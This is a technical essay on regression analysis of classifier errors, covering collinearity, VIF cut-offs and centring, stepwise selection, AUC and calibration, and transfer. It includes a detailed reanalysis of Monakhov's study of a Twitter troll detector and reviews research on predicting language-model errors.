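The product's parts 10u, 10v and uv have variances of 100, 100 and 1. A regression on x and z accounts for the first two, so R² is 200/201 and the product's VIF is 201. If the analyst centres both features before multiplying them, the product is uv, which is uncorrelated with u and v, so its VIF is 1.

Centring lowers the interaction term's VIF from 201 to 1, but it does not make the coefficient more precise. In O'Brien's formula, the variance of a coefficient depends on the VIF divided by the predictor's variance. Centring also lowers the predictor's variance from 201 to 1, so the ratio and the standard error stay the same.

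The coefficient and the predictions stay the same too. Suppose the log-odds of a right answer are

3 − 0.2x − 0.4z + 0.05xz

With centred features, the same equation is

2 + 0.3u + 0.1v + 0.05uv

For a text with x = 11 and z = 12, both give log-odds of 2.6, or a probability of 93%.

Centring changes only the coefficients of the single features. The coefficient for x goes from −0.2, the slope when z is zero, to 0.3, the slope when z is at its average. Its standard error falls to about a tenth of its previous size, because no data lie near a z of zero. Computing the slope at the average z from the uncentred equation gives the same small standard error.

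The same is true of real data. Echambadi and Hess (2007), in *Mean-Centering Does Not Alleviate Collinearity Problems in Moderated Multiple Regression Models*, proved the result for linear regression and illustrated it with 10,203 consumer ratings of products sold under an existing brand name. The predictors included the brand's perceived quality and how easily the new product could substitute for the brand's usual ones. Centring reduced the VIF of the interaction between these two predictors from 16.05 to 1.02, but the interaction's coefficient remained 0.034 and its standard error 0.005. The coefficient for substitutability changed from −0.047 to 0.132, which a researcher could mistake for the correction of a wrong sign. The first figure is the effect of substitutability for a brand with a quality rating of zero, which is below the scale's minimum of one, and the second is the effect for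 a brand with the mean rating.

McClelland, Irwin and colleagues (2016), in *Multicollinearity is a red herring in the search for moderator variables*, recommend not computing VIFs when testing an interaction. They note that a suitable shift of the zero point can always remove the correlation between a feature and the product of the two features, but no shift can change the correlation between the features themselves. In their artificial example, the product's VIF was 32.7 with raw features, 1.18 with centred ones and 1.00 with another choice of zero point, while its coefficient stayed at 0.152 with a standard error of 0.057.

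Their article replied to one that had recommended centring as a remedy for some forms of multicollinearity. Iacobucci and Schneider (2017), in *Mean centering, multicollinearity, and moderators in multiple regression*, answered that centring can make the coefficients clearer and leaves the overall fit unchanged. Both sides accept those two points and disagree mainly over whether lowering a correlation that never harmed the interaction estimate counts as reducing multicollinearity.

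Textbooks also still disagree about centring. *Mean centering is not necessary in regression analyses* (2025) quotes one that calls it necessary and another that says it has little benefit. The paper also warns that centring may make people more likely to misread the coefficient for x. The centred coefficient describes the effect of x in an average text, but people may take it as the effect in every text. When the model includes an interaction, x has no single effect across all texts.

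In an error regression that includes the true label, the product of the label and a feature can have a high VIF simply because of how the two variables are coded. If half of the texts belong to each class and the feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, its product with a 0-or-1 label has a VIF of 102. Centring the feature and coding the label as −½ and ½ reduces the VIF to 1. Deleting the product because of its high VIF would remove the term that shows whether the feature affects the two classes differently.

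### How the rule of 10 changed the troll study

Monakhov reached the final equation for the troll detector through five models. Model 1 had all seven features and no interactions. Model 2 dropped the three features based on cosine similarity and added all six products of the remaining four. The features were still uncentred, and the VIFs were very high.

| Term in Model 2 | VIF |
|---|---|
| Relative length × cross-tweet representation | 918.0 |
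| Relative length | 781.2 |
| Word frequency × cross-tweet representation | 477.9 |
| Word frequency | 464.8 |
| Unique words ratio | 74.5 |
| Unique words ratio × cross-tweet representation | 51.2 |
| Relative length × unique words ratio | 35.6 |
| Cross-tweet representation | 34.4 |
| Word frequency × relative length | 13.8 |
| Word frequency × unique words ratio | 9.6 |

The highest values arise because the cross-tweet score is almost exactly 5 for any tweet without exclusive words. Such tweets make up 34% of the right answers and 79% of the wrong ones, or about 56% of a balanced sample. For more than half of the tweets, the product of length and this score is therefore almost exactly five times the length, so length and the product are nearly duplicates until the analyst centres the score.

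Monakhov instead followed a textbook rule that VIFs above 10 indicate serious overlap, and deleted the three products that contain the cross-tweet score. Monakhov then dropped the product of word frequency and unique words ratio to get Model 4, and the product of word frequency and length to get Model 5, and centred the features only after settling on Model 5.

The models' deviances show how much the deletions worsened the fit. The deviance is −2 times the log-likelihood, so a lower value means a better fit. For the 7,995 tweets, an equation with only an intercept has a deviance of 11,083. The article gives the improvement for Model 5 and the change at each deletion, which is enough to calculate the other models' deviances. Monakhov compared equations by AIC, which adds 2 to the deviance for each coefficient, and lower values are better.

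| Model | Products included | Deviance | AIC | McFadden's R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | All six | 6,577 | 6,599 | 0.41 |
| 3 | Three, none with the cross-tweet score | 6,965 | 6,981 | 0.37 |
| 4 | Frequency × length and length × unique words ratio | 6,966 | 6,980 | 0.37 |
| 5 | Length × unique words ratio | 6,988 | 7,000 | 0.37 |

Deleting the first three product terms raised the deviance by 388.3, yet the article describes Model 3's goodness of fit as slightly improved, with a McFadden's R² of 0.37. This is higher than Model 1's 0.36 but lower than Model 2's 0.41, which the article does not report.

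The loss may have gone unnoticed because the article gives the wrong AIC for Model 2. It reports 7,081.9 for Model 1 and 7,079.2 for Model 2, a difference of only 2.7. But it also reports that the deviance fell by 481.85, and Model 2 has just three more coefficients, so its AIC should be about 6,600. The reported 7,079.2 would fit an equation with the four features and no products, so it may come from an earlier step.

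The VIFs justified none of the five deletions. Dropping the product of word frequency and unique words ratio was reasonable because the deviance rose by only 0.97 (p = .33). Monakhov dropped the product of word frequency and length because of a VIF of 12.39, but this raised the deviance by 21.64, a small but clearly significant loss. The three products with the cross-tweet score improved the fit far more than their collinearity could have harmed the one interaction kept in the final equation. Centring the predictors first would have preserved the fit of Model 2 and all six interaction coefficients, and any remaining high VIFs would have indicated real overlap.

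A better reason to distrust those three products is that Monakhov computed the cross-tweet score from the network's errors. But that is a reason to remove the score itself, and Model 5 keeps it while leaving out the products, which considerably improved the fit. The published interaction of −0.39 between length and unique words ratio comes from this model, and the coefficient might have been different in Model 2.

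### How high is too high

Jeng (2023), in *Why a Variance Inflation Factor of 10 Is Not an Ideal Cutoff*, notes that researchers have proposed VIF cut-offs from 2 to 10 and that none is generally accepted. O'Brien objects to any fixed cut-off because the VIF is only one of several influences on a coefficient's standard error. He compares two hypothetical linear regressions. In the first, a predictor has a VIF of 1.25, the sample has 100 cases, and the predictors explain 40% of the outcome's variance. In the second, the VIF is 40, but there are 1,585 cases and the predictors explain 95% of the variance. If the coefficient is three times its standard error in the first regression, the same coefficient is 7.35 times its standard error in the second, so a cut-off of 10 would reject the more precise estimate.

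A coefficient's standard error already includes the effect of overlap between features, so the analyst should check it first. In Monakhov's final equation, the coefficient for length is 0.41 with a standard error of 0.03. Even if its VIF were ten times as high, the standard error would be about 0.09, and the coefficient would still be clearly different from zero. The VIF is more useful when the confidence interval is too wide, because it helps show whether the cause is overlap or too few classifier errors.

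A low VIF does not mean that a coefficient is right. Kalnins and Praitis Hill (2023), in *The VIF Score. What is it Good For?*, point out that leaving a relevant variable out of a regression lowers the VIFs but can bias the coefficients. In the invented film reviews, where long reviews contained more quotations, quotation has a VIF of 1 when it is the only predictor and 1.2 when length is added. Its coefficient is 0.37 in the first equation and −0.29 in the second, so the equation with the lower VIF gives the wrong sign.

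Kalnins and Praitis Hill (2024), in *Additional caution regarding rules of thumb for variance inflation factors*, confirm O'Brien's finding that very high VIFs can be harmless, but only if the regression is correctly specified. If a relevant variable is missing, correlation among the others can magnify the bias and produce significant results for features that have no effect. Few error regressions include everything that makes a text difficult. If two correlated features have large coefficients with opposite signs where the analyst expected the same sign, a missing variable may be the cause, even when both coefficients are highly significant.

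### Remedies and what they change

More labelled texts would reduce the standard errors without changing what the coefficients mean. The most useful additions are texts that don't follow the usual correlation between the features, such as short texts with rare words. An analyst can pick these texts before labelling them, so the selection does not depend on the classifier's errors.

Without more data, the analyst has to choose which question to ask. The table shows several options for the two rarity measures, which have a correlation of 0.95.

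| Option | Coefficient (standard error) | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Keep both | −0.20 (0.16) and −0.20 (0.16) | Each measure among texts equal on the other |
| Drop the second | −0.39 (0.05) | The first measure, including what it shares with the second |
| Average the two | −0.40 (0.05) | Both measures rising together |
| Residualise the second | −0.39 (0.05) and −0.20 (0.16) | The first measure with everything shared, and the rest of the second |

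Dropping a near-duplicate feature is sensible if the analyst decides to do so before looking at the errors and both features measure the same property. O'Brien gives the example of two school achievement tests. In a regression with both, each test's coefficient estimates how achievement relates to grades when achievement is held constant, which is hardly useful to know. But if the features measure different things, such as length and topic, and one is dropped, the other's coefficient may reflect both.

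Averaging two correlated measures keeps information from both and can reduce random measurement error. The analyst must first standardise them and make sure that high values mean the same thing, for example by reversing the sign of word frequency before combining it with rank. The average cannot show which measure matters more. Averaging also makes little sense for features that don't share a meaning, such as length and negation, because nobody could interpret the resulting coefficient.

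To residualise a feature, the analyst predicts it from the other feature with a linear regression and keeps only the difference between the actual and predicted values. The VIFs fall to 1, but the residualised feature's coefficient and standard error are the same as when both original features were in the equation. The other feature's coefficient changes because it now includes everything the two features share. That may be appropriate if the other feature influences the residualised one, as length influences the number of quotations. For two measures of word rarity, the choice of which one to residualise is arbitrary.

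Ridge regression and the elastic net keep all the features but penalise large coefficients. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared coefficients. That sum is 0.16 for coefficients of −0.40 and 0.00 but 0.08 for −0.20 and −0.20, so ridge regression tends to divide an effect equally between near-duplicate features. The lasso penalises the sum of the absolute values, which is 0.40 in both cases. It often keeps one feature and sets the other's coefficient to exactly zero, and which one it keeps can depend on small differences in the data. The elastic net combines the two penalties. All three methods pull coefficients towards zero, so the usual standard errors and p-values no longer apply.

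Spitale and Germani (2026), in *FakeSpotter*, used an elastic net for features that overlapped severely. GPT-4o mini scored 764 social media posts and news articles on 19 features, such as emotional language and logical inconsistency, and logistic regressions used the scores to estimate whether each text was misinformation. These regressions predicted a text's label rather than a classifier's errors, but overlapping features raise the same problem in both cases. Manipulative or directive language had a VIF of 78 in short texts and 80 in long ones, and its correlation with emotional language in short texts was 0.92. The models still classified about 79% of new texts correctly, so the overlap did not prevent useful predictions.

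The coefficients are harder to trust. References that contest a claim were more common in false texts, but the model for long texts treated them as evidence that a text is true, giving this feature its largest coefficient in magnitude, −1.455. Spitale and Germani suggest that once the model accounts for the other signs of misinformation, the feature reflects the evidence-based criticism typical of good journalism. That is possible, but the feature's scores had a correlation of 0.82 with those for manipulative language, and the model was fitted to only about 234 long texts. The coefficients varied little when the researchers refitted the model to five subsets of these texts. However, any two subsets shared three quarters of their texts, and the penalty makes coefficients more stable, so this stability is weak evidence for the negative sign.

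### Single-feature and joint models side by side

An analyst can also report each feature's coefficient both alone and in the joint equation. Each of the two rarity measures has a coefficient of −0.39 alone and −0.20 when both are included, with much wider intervals in the second case. The comparison shows that the two measures capture mostly the same information.

*What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2026) used logistic regression to relate 16 features of reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that some language models write before they answer, to whether the final answer was correct. Four models attempted mathematics problems in ten languages. The main analysis fitted a separate regression for each combination of feature, language and model, partly to avoid multicollinearity. An appendix added joint regressions with a ridge penalty. In both analyses, a feature's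 effect is the change in predicted accuracy when the feature rises from one standard deviation below its mean to one above.

The strongest features kept the direction of their effects in the joint regressions. Accuracy was higher when more steps contributed to the final answer and when a trace was closer in meaning to the English one, and lower when more steps expressed confusion or revised earlier work. Most effects were smaller than in the single-feature regressions. Results were more mixed for the eight features that measure the share of steps serving a given purpose, such as planning, calculating or checking. If each step has exactly one purpose, these shares add up to 1, so an ordinary regression could not estimate all eight coefficients.

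The ridge penalty makes it harder to compare the joint regression with the single-feature ones, because it shrinks coefficients even when features don't overlap. Ki and colleagues attribute the smaller effects in the joint regression to adjusting for other features, but part of the reduction probably comes from the penalty. Fitting the single-feature regressions with the same penalty, or the joint one without it where possible, would help separate the two causes.

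Single-feature regressions avoid multicollinearity but not confounding. For example, a model's output may contain more expressions of confusion on harder problems, which the model would get wrong more often even if it wrote nothing. The single-feature coefficient for confusion then includes the effect of difficulty, and so does the coefficient from the joint regression unless another feature measures difficulty.

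### Why stepwise selection makes p-values too small

Monakhov also used stepwise selection, which lets software choose the predictors. In the backward version, the software starts with all the terms, removes the one whose removal lowers the AIC most, refits the equation, and repeats this until no removal lowers the AIC. The p-values in the final table are calculated as if the analyst had planned that equation from the start.

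A term with no real effect survives selection if it reduces the deviance by more than 2, which happens by chance about 16% of the time. For a p-value below .05, the reduction must exceed 3.84, which happens 5% of the time. About a third (5/16) of the useless terms that survive will therefore have p-values below .05, instead of one in twenty. These figures assume that the terms do not overlap, but even when they do, the p-values do not account for the candidate terms that were dropped.

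Selection also exaggerates coefficients, because a weak effect is kept mainly in samples that overestimate it. If a coefficient's true value equals its standard error, the estimates that this AIC rule keeps average about twice the true value.

When features overlap, which one stays in the model may also depend on chance. The first measure of word rarity might be kept in one sample and the second in another. Either way, the final table would show a coefficient near −0.39 with a standard error of 0.05, but not that the other measure could have replaced the one listed.

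Selecting terms cannot explain the significant results in the troll study. The weakest term in the final equation, the interaction of −0.39, is almost eight times its standard error, and choosing among a dozen or so terms would hardly ever produce that by chance. Selection is more likely to produce spurious results with only a few dozen classifier errors, when many p-values lie close to .05.

The analyst can avoid the problem by choosing terms on one half of the texts and computing the p-values on the other half, or by listing the terms in advance and keeping them all, significant or not. The second option is usually better for an accurate classifier, which makes too few errors to divide between two halves.

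## Whether the regression predicts errors on new texts

A feature can have a highly significant coefficient and still be almost useless for finding a classifier's errors. Suppose a classifier gets 5,350 of 60,000 texts wrong, and a feature occurs in 52.4% of the misclassified texts and 50% of the others. The odds ratio for an error is 1.10, with a p-value of about .001. But someone who checked only texts with this feature would find 93 errors per 1,000 texts, compared with 89 in texts picked at random. *Variable selection for causal inference, prediction, and descriptive research* warns that when the dataset is large, selecting predictors by significance can add such small associations to a model.

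A feature may predict errors poorly even if its odds ratio is large. *Interpretation of Genetic Association Studies* considers a genetic marker that 80% of people with a disease carry. If the odds ratio is 1.5, 73% of healthy people also carry it; at 10, 29% do, and at 50, 7% do. An error regression combines several features, so it may predict better than any one of them, but its coefficients and p-values don't show how well it predicts. To find out, the analyst has to test it on texts that were not used to fit it.

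### Measuring the predictions

For each new text, the regression predicts the risk of error, which is one minus the predicted probability of a right answer. Here are invented risks for five texts.

| Text | Predicted risk | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | Wrong |
| B | 0.20 | Right |
| C | 0.12 | Wrong |
| D | 0.10 | Right |
| E | 0.05 | Right |

The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen misclassified text has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen correctly classified one. The table has six pairs of a misclassified and a correctly classified text, and only C and B are in the wrong order, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The estimate is imprecise when the test set has few errors. For example, with 20 errors and many correctly classified texts, an AUC of 0.70 has a 95% interval from about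 0.57 to 0.83.

Precision among the top-ranked texts is the share of the k texts with the highest predicted risk that the classifier got wrong. It is 50% for the top two texts, A and B. This measure is most relevant when a person has time to check only a fixed number of texts.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and actual error rates. The classifier should mislabel roughly 20% of the texts with a predicted risk of about 20%. To calculate the expected calibration error, the analyst sorts the texts into bands of similar risk, finds the gap between the average prediction and the actual error rate in each band, and averages the gaps, weighting each band by its number of texts. If the gap is 2 percentage points for 8,000 texts and 7 points for 2,000, the expected calibration error is 3 percentage points, or 0.03.

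A regression can have a good AUC but poor calibration, or the reverse. Halving every risk predicted by a well-calibrated regression would make the predictions too low, but the AUC would stay the same because the ranking of the texts would not change. In *BIMS-GA*, a study of biomarkers for pancreatic cancer, two of five classifiers gave unreliable probabilities even though their AUCs differed by less than 0.05. Predicting the average risk for every text can be well calibrated, but it has an AUC of 0.5 because it ranks no text above another.

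### When errors are rare

Suppose a detector flags 80% of a classifier's errors and 20% of its right answers.

| Test set | Errors flagged | Right answers flagged | Share of alarms that are errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, 2,000 texts | 800 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 | 80% |
| 9% errors, 10,000 texts | 720 of 900 | 1,820 of 9,100 | 28% |

The detector's accuracy is 80% on both test sets. This is far better than guessing on the balanced set, but on the other set a detector that never flagged anything would be more accurate, at 91%.

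Before the alarm, the odds that a text is an error are 900/9,100, or 0.099. An alarm multiplies them by 0.8/0.2 = 4, which gives 0.396, so 28% of alarms are correct. This multiplier, called the likelihood ratio, was 7.7 for the biomarker test in *BIMS-GA*. In the study's own sample, which contained many tumours by design, 90% of positive results were correct. The share would be 46% if a tenth of the people tested had the disease and 29% if a twentieth did. By the same arithmetic, about 37% of alarms would be correct on Monakhov's full test set if the 85.89% reported on a balanced sample held equally for right and wrong answers. A predictor built from the errors may have inflated that 85.89%.

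A detector may still be worth using even if only 28% of the texts it flags are misclassified. A person who checks the flagged texts reads about 3.5 texts for each error found, instead of 11 when picking texts at random. Only 2.4% of the unflagged texts are misclassified, so the detector can also help decide which texts don't need to be checked again.

The AUC does not depend on how common errors are, so an analyst can estimate it from a balanced sample. Estimating precision requires the true proportion of errors, and predicting the risk of an error requires correcting the intercept for the balanced sampling.

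### The classifier's confidence as a baseline

A classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to the class it predicts. Ranking texts by confidence, lowest first, requires no linguistic features or additional labels. An error regression is useful for prediction only if it predicts errors better than this ranking does.

It can do so when the classifier is too confident about some kinds of text. In this invented example, the percentages are error rates.

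| | Confidence about 70% | Confidence about 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic texts | 45% | 20% |
| Other texts | 29% | 4% |

Sarcasm helps predict errors even when the classifier's confidence is known, because the classifier mislabels sarcastic texts more often than other texts with the same confidence. Length might not help, even if the classifier makes many more errors on short texts. If its confidence is correspondingly lower on short texts, it is equally likely to mislabel short and long texts with the same confidence.

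The analyst can fit one regression with confidence alone, one with the features alone and one with both, then compare them on new texts to see what the features add. *Developing clinical prediction models* describes this comparison as a way to judge any predictor. Confidence c should enter as ln(c/(1−c)), because the regression with confidence alone would then have an intercept of 0 and a coefficient of 1 if the classifier were perfectly calibrated. If the AUC is 0.68 with the features, 0.80 with confidence and 0.81 with both, the features predict errors but add almost nothing to confidence.

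A regression meant to describe which texts are hard should exclude the classifier's confidence, because confidence may be a mediator, and including it could hide much of a feature's association with errors.

A language model that returns only text can rate its own confidence, and other self-ratings, such as effort, may also help predict its errors. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) uses the AUC to test how well these ratings separate right answers from wrong ones across 38 tasks.

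### What text features have added

Linguistic features did slightly better in an early comparison. In *Accountable Error Characterization*, Misra, Liu and Mahmud (2021) trained a neural network to label film reviews as negative, neutral or positive, then ran it on 11,664 tweets about airlines. It labelled 60% of the tweets correctly, less than the 63% it would have got by labelling every tweet negative.

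Misra and colleagues took all 4,655 misclassified tweets and an equal number of correctly classified ones, and trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on 80% of them. Its features included emotional words, grammatical relations, questions, thanks, and mentions of times and dates. The forest estimated an 82% risk of error for a complaint about being on hold for 90 minutes, which the network had labelled neutral. On the remaining 1,862 tweets, they compared the forest with uncertainty sampling, which picks the texts the network is least confident about. The error counts below follow from the precision figures they report.

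| Tweets checked | Errors found by uncertainty sampling | Errors found by the random forest |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 7 |
| 20 | 15 | 16 |
| 30 | 23 | 25 |
| 40 | 30 | 33 |
| 50 | 37 | 38 |

The two methods never differ by more than three tweets, so chance could explain the forest's lead. Half of the test tweets were errors, and a cut-off that gives 76% precision there would give about 24% if only 9% were errors. The forest also had the advantage of learning from 7,448 labelled airline tweets, while the network was trained only on film reviews. Anyone with that many labelled tweets could retrain the network on them instead. The study did not combine the two rankings, so it doesn't show whether using the features with confidence predicts errors better than confidence alone.

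Hua, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Discover, Explanation, Improvement*, came closer to answering that question because their method uses the classifier's probabilities. It groups labelled texts by these probabilities, the texts' embeddings and the classifier's errors, then flags new texts that fall into groups with low accuracy. On average over nine datasets, BERT misclassified 63% of the flagged texts, compared with 51% of texts picked for low confidence. For RoBERTa, a similar model, the figures were 57% and 50%.

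The advantage varied widely between datasets. For BERT, it was largest on three sets of online comments about gender, race or religion. For RoBERTa, low confidence was slightly better on three of the nine datasets. The results suggest that texts can contain information about errors that confidence does not reflect. But the method relied on embeddings to find that information. Hua and colleagues used linguistic features such as negation and sentence length only afterwards, to describe the groups, so a regression on a handful of such features might not capture it.

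*From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* predicts errors before the language model has answered. The researchers tested seven models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on five datasets of idioms, metaphors and metonymy, such as "Washington" for the US government. One of their four measures is surprisal, which for a token (a word or part of a word) is

−log₂ P(token | all earlier tokens)

so improbable tokens have high values. Another is entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The researchers gave the mean and maximum of each measure in a sentence to a logistic regression and to a small neural network.

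The study compared the four measures with simpler summaries of the input, such as its mean log-probability. These baselines measure how predictable the sentence is to the model, not how confident the model is in its answer, so the study doesn't show whether the four measures would improve error predictions based on confidence. With logistic regression, the four measures hardly improved even on mean log-probability. The F1 score for detecting errors rose by more than five points in two of the 35 combinations of model and dataset and fell by more than five in one.

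The small neural network did better on the larger models. For the 14-billion-parameter model on metonymy with common nouns, it raised F1 from 0 to 33.5. Adding measures of the phrase at issue raised F1 to 40.4, but someone must mark that phrase in every text.

F1 also makes these results hard to interpret. If a share e of the answers is wrong, flagging every answer gives an F1 of 2e/(1 + e). On the same metonymy dataset, every baseline scored 98.9 for the one-billion-parameter Llama model, with both kinds of predictor. Flagging every answer would give that score if 97.8% of the answers were wrong, so the predictors probably flagged them all. An F1 of 0 can occur just because no predicted risk reaches the threshold for an alarm. In either case, the AUC would have shown whether the ranking was informative.

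A recent study of historical language had little success in predicting errors. In *Lost in Translation?*, Chatterjee, Schöffel and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the grammatical gender of nouns in medieval Occitan, a Romance language of southern France. They then tried to predict one model's 294 errors using XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, with 57 features such as word endings, sentence length and neighbouring parts of speech. The AUC was 0.62 in five-fold cross-validation, which tests each fifth of the data on a model trained on the other four fifths.

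An AUC of 0.62 is of limited practical use. If 9% of texts are errors and the risk scores of right and wrong answers follow two normal curves of equal width, checking the riskiest tenth of the texts would find about 18% of the errors. A random tenth would find 10%, and a predictor with an AUC of 0.84 would find about 46%. Chatterjee and colleagues describe the features that most influence the XGBoost model's predictions as "error drivers", among them a lack of adjectives just after the noun, but that model separates errors from right answers only weakly. The study also has about five errors per feature and makes no comparison with the gender model's confidence.

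### Predicting success on new tasks

Zhou and colleagues got much better results using the demands that GPT-4o had rated for 16,108 test questions. For each of 15 language models, they trained a random forest to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly. Its inputs were the 18 demands and a score for how hard the answer is to guess. They compared it with a random forest that used the average embedding of the question's words, and with a Llama model they had fine-tuned on the text of the questions.

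The researchers tested each predictor on new questions from familiar tasks, on tasks left out of training, and on whole benchmarks left out of training. The table shows each predictor's AUC, with the expected calibration error in brackets, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the accurate ones.

| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated demands | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.75 (0.04) |
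| Word embeddings | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.48 (0.11) |
| Llama model | 0.84 (0.04) | 0.79 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.12) |

On familiar tasks, the Llama model predicted about as well as the rated demands, but it took 300 hours to train on a graphics processor, compared with four seconds for the forest. On new benchmarks, the AUC of the embeddings for GPT-4o fell from 0.85 to 0.40, which is worse than guessing, while the AUC of the rated demands fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. The embeddings had probably picked up the topics of particular benchmarks, which don't predict difficulty on other benchmarks.

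Even the rated demands predicted less well for some models. For OpenAI's o1, the AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the 20 benchmarks cover too few combinations of demands and contain too few questions that are very hard for the strongest models.

These AUCs may overstate how well an error regression would predict errors within a single corpus. GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 27% on a chemistry benchmark to 99% on one about dates. A predictor that could tell hard benchmarks from easy ones would therefore rank many questions correctly, even if it could not tell which chemistry questions GPT-4o would get wrong. An analyst with texts from several sources should also calculate the AUC within each source.

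Zhou and colleagues did not test whether adding the demands to the models' confidence improves prediction either. Their simplest baseline predicted average accuracy for every question, which gives an AUC of 0.5. They cite earlier work in which a model's own uncertainty predicted no better than an external predictor, and note that measuring this uncertainty usually requires running the model first. Rated demands are therefore more useful for choosing a model before asking the question than for checking an existing answer.

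### Fitting on one source and scoring on another

An error regression may fail on a new corpus because the same feature relates to errors differently there. For example, long film reviews may be easy to classify because they contain more opinions, while long product reviews may be hard because they contain lists of specifications. The regression may also fail when developers update the classifier. Misra and colleagues planned to have people label the tweets with the highest predicted risk and retrain the network on them. If that worked, the network would stop making many of those errors, but the old regression would still predict a high risk of error for the same kinds of tweet.

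To test whether the regression transfers between sources, the analyst fits it on each one and scores it on both. These AUCs are invented, and those for a regression fitted and scored on the same source come from cross-validation.

| Fitted on | Scored on film reviews | Scored on product reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Product reviews | 0.63 | 0.72 |

The regression fitted on film reviews reaches only 0.59 on product reviews, while one fitted on product reviews with the same features reaches 0.72. The features are therefore still useful for predicting errors on product reviews, but the coefficients fitted on film reviews don't transfer. The analyst should also test how well the classifier's confidence predicts errors on product reviews, since it may transfer better than the regression.

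Everything estimated from the first source must stay fixed, including the means and standard deviations used to standardise the features. If the average film review has 200 words and the average product review has 50, standardising each source separately would give both a standardised length of zero, and the regression would treat them as equally long.

The regression may rank new texts by risk as well as it ranked the old ones, even if its predicted risks are wrong. Suppose the error rate rises from 9% to 18%, but the features are distributed as before within the right answers and within the wrong ones. The AUC stays the same, but every predicted risk is too low. As with a balanced sample, only the intercept needs correcting. The analyst adds 0.80 to it, the difference between the new and old log-odds of an error. This requires only enough labelled texts from the new source to estimate its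 error rate. If the slopes have changed as well, the analyst needs to refit the regression.

When the classifier is updated, the analyst can run the old and new versions on the same labelled texts and fit the regression to the old version's errors on half of them. The analyst can then measure how well the regression predicts each version's errors on the other half. Both versions are scored on the same texts, so a much lower AUC for the new version would point to a change in the classifier.

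A random split of a single corpus can make a regression look more transferable than it is, because texts by the same author or about the same event end up in both the training and test sets. Holding out whole authors, topics or months gives a more realistic test. For their gender models, Chatterjee and colleagues similarly kept all spellings of a noun in the same fold, so that a model could not score well just by recognising a noun from training.

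## Whether the regression explains the classifier

An error regression may predict errors well on new texts without explaining why the classifier makes them. Suppose a classifier of film reviews makes more errors on reviews that contain rare words. An analyst might then make any of four claims, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Errors are more common in reviews with rare words | Error rates for labelled reviews with and without rare words |
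| Rare words predict errors after adjustment for length, topic and other features | A regression that includes those features, checked on new reviews |
| Replacing a common word with a rare one would change the classifier's predictions | Predictions for the same reviews before and after the replacement |
| The network computes something like word rarity | Measurements of the network's internal activity, and experiments that alter it |

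An error regression alone supports only claims about error rates and adjusted prediction. It compares different reviews, so its coefficient shows the effect of a replacement only if there are no unmeasured confounders. It provides no information about the network's internal activity.

Researchers easily mistake prediction for causation. *Benchmarking Sociolinguistic Diversity in Swahili NLP*, for example, presents its regressions under a heading in which Sheng and tribal terms "drive" mispredictions. But the coefficients compare responses by different people, so they don't show whether the words themselves cause the errors. Testing that would require rewriting the responses in standard Swahili and running the models again.

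Replacing a word can also change a prediction even if the network doesn't compute the feature. Monakhov's troll detector started with pretrained embeddings only for words that occurred at least five times in the 2.6 million cleaned tweets. Every other word started as a list of zeros, which training could improve only if the word appeared in the training tweets. Replacing a common word with one of these rare words would remove most of the information the network had about the common word. That could easily change the prediction, even if no part of the network measures how rare words are.

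### From the detector's errors to troll writing

Monakhov wanted to learn what distinguishes troll writing, as well as where the detector fails. The regression shows that certain features make a tweet easier to classify, such as greater length without very rare words. The detector was also right more often on troll tweets (29,387 of 31,653, or 92.8%) than on congressional ones (25,265 of 28,351, or 89.1%). From these two results, Monakhov infers that something intrinsic to troll writing makes it easier to label, probably a skewed distribution of one or more linguistic features. The article's conclusion goes further and describes the features that helped classification as inherently present in troll tweets.

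This doesn't follow, as an invented example shows.

| | Troll tweets | Congressional tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on short tweets | 90% | 80% |
| Accuracy on long tweets | 98% | 92% |
| Share of tweets that are long | 40% | 70% |
| Overall accuracy | 93.2% | 88.4% |

Length helps the detector in both groups, and the detector does better on troll tweets. But the trolls write fewer long tweets, so the conclusion is false even though both premises are true. To support it, Monakhov would have had to compare the regression's features between the two groups, which the article does not do at this step.

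A later article, *Early detection of internet trolls* (Monakhov, 2020), used the same two collections and mentions that the congressional tweets are longer on average. At least one of the features that made tweets easier to classify, greater length, is therefore more typical of Congress than of trolls.

The difference in accuracy may not come from the writing. The detector labeled 32,473 tweets "troll", although only 31,653 tweets were by trolls. By the usual signal detection formulas, a slightly stricter threshold for the "troll" label would have made both accuracies about 91%.

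The two collections differ in subject as well as date, because members of Congress write about their work. When Monakhov treated each collection as a single topic, the top ten words for Congress included "thank", "bill" and "vote", while those for the trolls included "police", "man" and "workout". Monakhov had looked for genuine tweets with similar dates and topics and called the congressional collection a reasonable compromise. The choice of comparison tweets matters. According to the 2020 article, one earlier study found troll tweets longer than its comparison tweets, and another found them shorter.

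### Monakhov's further evidence

The 2019 article later compares the two groups directly. Monakhov used a topic model, which sorts words that tend to occur together into topics, and measured how closely the main words of each topic belong together. With 17 topics, this coherence score averaged 0.35 for the trolls and 0.51 for Congress. With one topic, it was still 0.35 for the trolls but only 0.07 for Congress. Monakhov attributes this pattern to the trolls' need to keep repeating a few signal words, such as "Trump", while hiding the repetition. They therefore put these words into tweets on all sorts of subjects, which creates unnaturally strong links between the signal words and many other words.

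Monakhov also compared the words within each tweet. In a random sample of 2,000 tweets, the most similar pair of words had an average cosine similarity of 0.70 in congressional tweets and 0.64 in troll tweets. For the least similar pair, the averages were −0.10 and −0.03. Word similarities thus span a narrower range in troll tweets on average, which fits the idea of signal words spread over many contexts.

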